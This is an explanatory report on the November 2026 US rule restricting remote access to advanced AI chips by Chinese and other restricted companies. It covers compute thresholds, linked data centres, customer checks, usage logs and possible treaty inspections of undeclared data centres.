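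Evidence that a Chinese company has used a particular chip does not show that anybody smuggled it. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Singh also reports. The claim is unconfirmed, and even if it is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad, which many lawyers thought was legal at the time.

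### The US rule on remote access

The BIS rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", published on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. In its press release, BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule came into force on publication, although the Korea Times reported that it took effect when BIS released it on 16 November. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change the rule.

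The central provision applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre outside the United States. They need a licence if they know that the data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold:

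| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Five racks could fit in one corner of a data hall. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy more than twice the computing power of those five racks in a year without a licence.

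The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, regardless of the site's size. An operator with 10,000 H100s exceeds it by renting 400 to each of two Chinese companies, because their combined access is 12.7 million TPP. The same operator would not exceed it if all its customers were European.

An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting chips between sites that work as one. The limit covers "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as one unit, and a digital link is enough. Suppose an operator offers a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Jakarta. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit if the sites are separate. If software moves the customer's work between them, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the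 computing power that serves restricted customers, so BIS can expect some of them to reorganise their networks to fall outside this definition.

The rule also covers a change of customer after delivery. An operator in Jakarta might buy 5,000 H100s in early 2026 for Indonesian customers, then agree in March 2027 to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. No chip moves, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Indonesia, so the operator needs authorisation from BIS. WilmerHale explain that this applies even to an operator who had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers who ship without a licence have to warn the buyer about this requirement in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

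Data centres that provided this much access before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale point out that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can finish under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

### Five countries, and the exemptions

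A second provision depends on the destination instead of the user. It adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Such a requirement already applied to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS can add others.

The applications may matter as much for monitoring as the refusals, because BIS will learn about purchases in these countries before the chips leave. Previously, it often had to ask sellers for their records afterwards. BIS will also consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country works with it on enforcement when deciding on an application. A government that refuses end-use checks could therefore make it harder for its data centres to buy chips. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Commerce may also use import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

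Recipients with a US parent are exempt from this requirement, but the exemption does not cover remote access. A US cloud company can import 5,000 B200s into Johor without a licence but needs one to rent 400 of them to a Chinese company.

The remote-access provision has its own exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. The system has to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" existing products or content, so one that also writes text or makes pictures does not qualify. The supplier also has to report the arrangement to BIS.

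Inspectors will find it difficult to verify that a customer uses its chips exclusively for a stated purpose, such as recommending products. A recommender can run on the same H100s as a language model, and a customer who needs 2,000 chips for a shop's evening traffic may not need 1,500 of them at four in the morning. An inspector would need to know what software ran on those chips at that hour.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because it controls exports, re-exports and transfers in foreign countries. According to an analysis in National Law Review, a Chinese company can still rent computing power in a US data centre without triggering the provision. US investigators can, however, obtain an American operator's records there with a court order, which they can't do in Johor.

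### An older test with a different result

BIS also says much of this renting was already illegal. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. Most companies took "entity" to mean the buyer or recipient. In the new rule's preamble, BIS argues that the term also covers a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it tells companies in breach to report themselves. National Law Review calls this reading surprising because BIS had let the business grow for years.

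The two tests catch different sites. The table assumes that each site rents H100s to a single Chinese company.

| H100s at the site | Rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | Share of the site | Over the new threshold? | Over half of the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 9.5 million | 100% | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 17.4 million | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1,100 | 17.4 million | 5.5% | Yes | No |
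| 20,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | 3.5% | No | No |

The older test has no minimum size, so BIS reads it as requiring a licence even for a tiny data centre built for one Chinese customer. But a very large site can serve many restricted customers without any one of them reaching half.

Both tests may be challenged in court. They conflict with BIS's earlier advice on computing services, and BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the power to control such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule without the act. The new provision is probably easier to defend legally where it controls future shipments of chips than where it restricts whom a foreign operator may serve with chips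 the operator already owns.

China's government rejects this approach. VOA reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries and promised "necessary measures". An operator in Malaysia could therefore face pressure from China if it obeys the rule and from the United States if it doesn't.

### What customer checks can show

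The rule relies on suppliers and data centres to find out who the users are. A supplier is expected to obtain the data centre's customer checks and be ready to show them to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control, so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by spinning off its cloud business. If a data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a breach unless the supplier resolves the matter before shipping.

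That presumption is the strongest part of the arrangement because it gives suppliers a reason to ask questions. They can now lose a sale if a question goes unanswered, whereas before they had some reason not to ask, since they could hardly be blamed for what they didn't know.

The checks begin with a company register. Suppose a start-up in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 H100s. It has no parent company, but a Chinese investor owns 30% of its shares, which carry 60% of the votes. A check that looked only for a majority owner would approve the start-up. Holland & Knight think the rule also requires data centres to check who controls a customer, so the investor's votes should count. If the investor holds those shares through a company in a secretive tax haven, the register may show only the name of a local lawyer.

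The data centre's customer may also be a genuine Singaporean business that works for somebody else. The exporter needs a licence if it has reason to know that this customer is training AI models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. So the exporter has to know something about the companies that the data centre's customers serve, and each of the businesses involved may regard that information as a trade secret.

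Under the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, BIS similarly requires buyers to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Otherwise, a buyer in Shanghai could lawfully receive an H200 and then rent it to an organisation that BIS wanted to exclude.

### Contracts, bills and usage logs

A rental contract names the customer, the number and type of chips, and the rental period. It is usually the quickest way to see whether an operator is over the threshold. Bills and bank records show who pays, and they are harder to fake because a bank has a copy. If a small design studio in Kuala Lumpur rents 1,000 H100s and a technology company in Hangzhou pays the bill, an investigator has reason to ask whether the Hangzhou company is using the chips.

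Usage logs record which account started a job, how many chips it used, how long it ran, and which internet address the user connected from. These patterns can distinguish one big training run from many small tasks. For example, 1,000 H100s working on one job for 30 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed perform about 10²⁴ operations. That is 0.2% of the Grok 4 example, but ten times the limit on further training that Scher and colleagues proposed for a treaty. If the same chips were serving a chatbot, the logs would show thousands of short requests that rise and fall with the time of day.

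Logs are less useful for establishing who the user is or what they are running. A customer can connect through a computer in another country and encrypt its data so that the operator never sees the model. Many operators rent out whole servers and log little more than whether they are switched on. The operator also keeps the logs, and can edit them if it is breaking the rule. Power readings offer a partial check. If the logs show 1,000 idle servers while the meter shows them drawing 10 MW, someone has changed the logs or the meter is wrong.

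Even perfect records at each site would not reveal a customer that spreads its rentals across operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator would provide 11.1 million TPP and stay under the threshold, while the customer would have 7,000 chips, enough to run more than 400 copies of a model that needs two servers. Connecting the sites for a single training run might make them linked data centres, but if the customer only ran finished models on them, no operator would have reason to suspect that the other nine contracts existed. Only an authority that could compare all ten contracts would notice, and no authority currently collects them.

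### Inspecting a site that nobody declared

A future treaty might let inspectors visit sites that a government had not declared. Satellite images, electricity records and informants can suggest that a building contains AI chips, but the dispute would continue until someone looked inside. Inspectors who found racks of AI chips could use the serial numbers to trace them to a factory or an earlier declaration. If they found a cold-storage warehouse instead, the accusing government would have to drop that suspicion, which is also useful when neither side trusts the other.

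Other treaties provide for such visits. The Additional Protocol, the strongest widely used form of nuclear inspection, lets inspectors ask for access to undeclared places, normally on 24 hours' notice. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection on another member's territory. None ever has, perhaps because governments fear that an unfounded accusation would embarrass them or that the accused would retaliate with a demand of its own.

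Advance notice of an inspection matters more at a data centre than at a chemical plant, because chips are easy to move. A site with 1,000 H100s has 125 servers, which together weigh about 15 tonnes and fit in one or two lorries. If removing a server takes 10 minutes, one crew could empty the racks in about 21 hours. A site with 80,000 H100s has 10,000 servers. Clearing it in a day would take about 70 crews and a long line of lorries that a satellite might photograph.

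Inspectors could ask to watch a site's exits from the moment they give notice of an inspection. They could also look for equipment left behind after chips were removed, such as liquid-cooling pipes, empty racks, high-capacity power connections and network cables. This equipment would not prove which chips had been there, but it would be hard to explain in a building that the owner says is a furniture warehouse.

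A state will want to protect military and commercial secrets during such a visit. It might cover screens, remove documents or let inspectors see only the chips and their serial numbers. Even this limited access would be enough to establish whether an undeclared data centre exists. If the treaty also limits what the chips may compute, the inspectors would need trustworthy logs, which the operator of a secret site is very unlikely to have kept.
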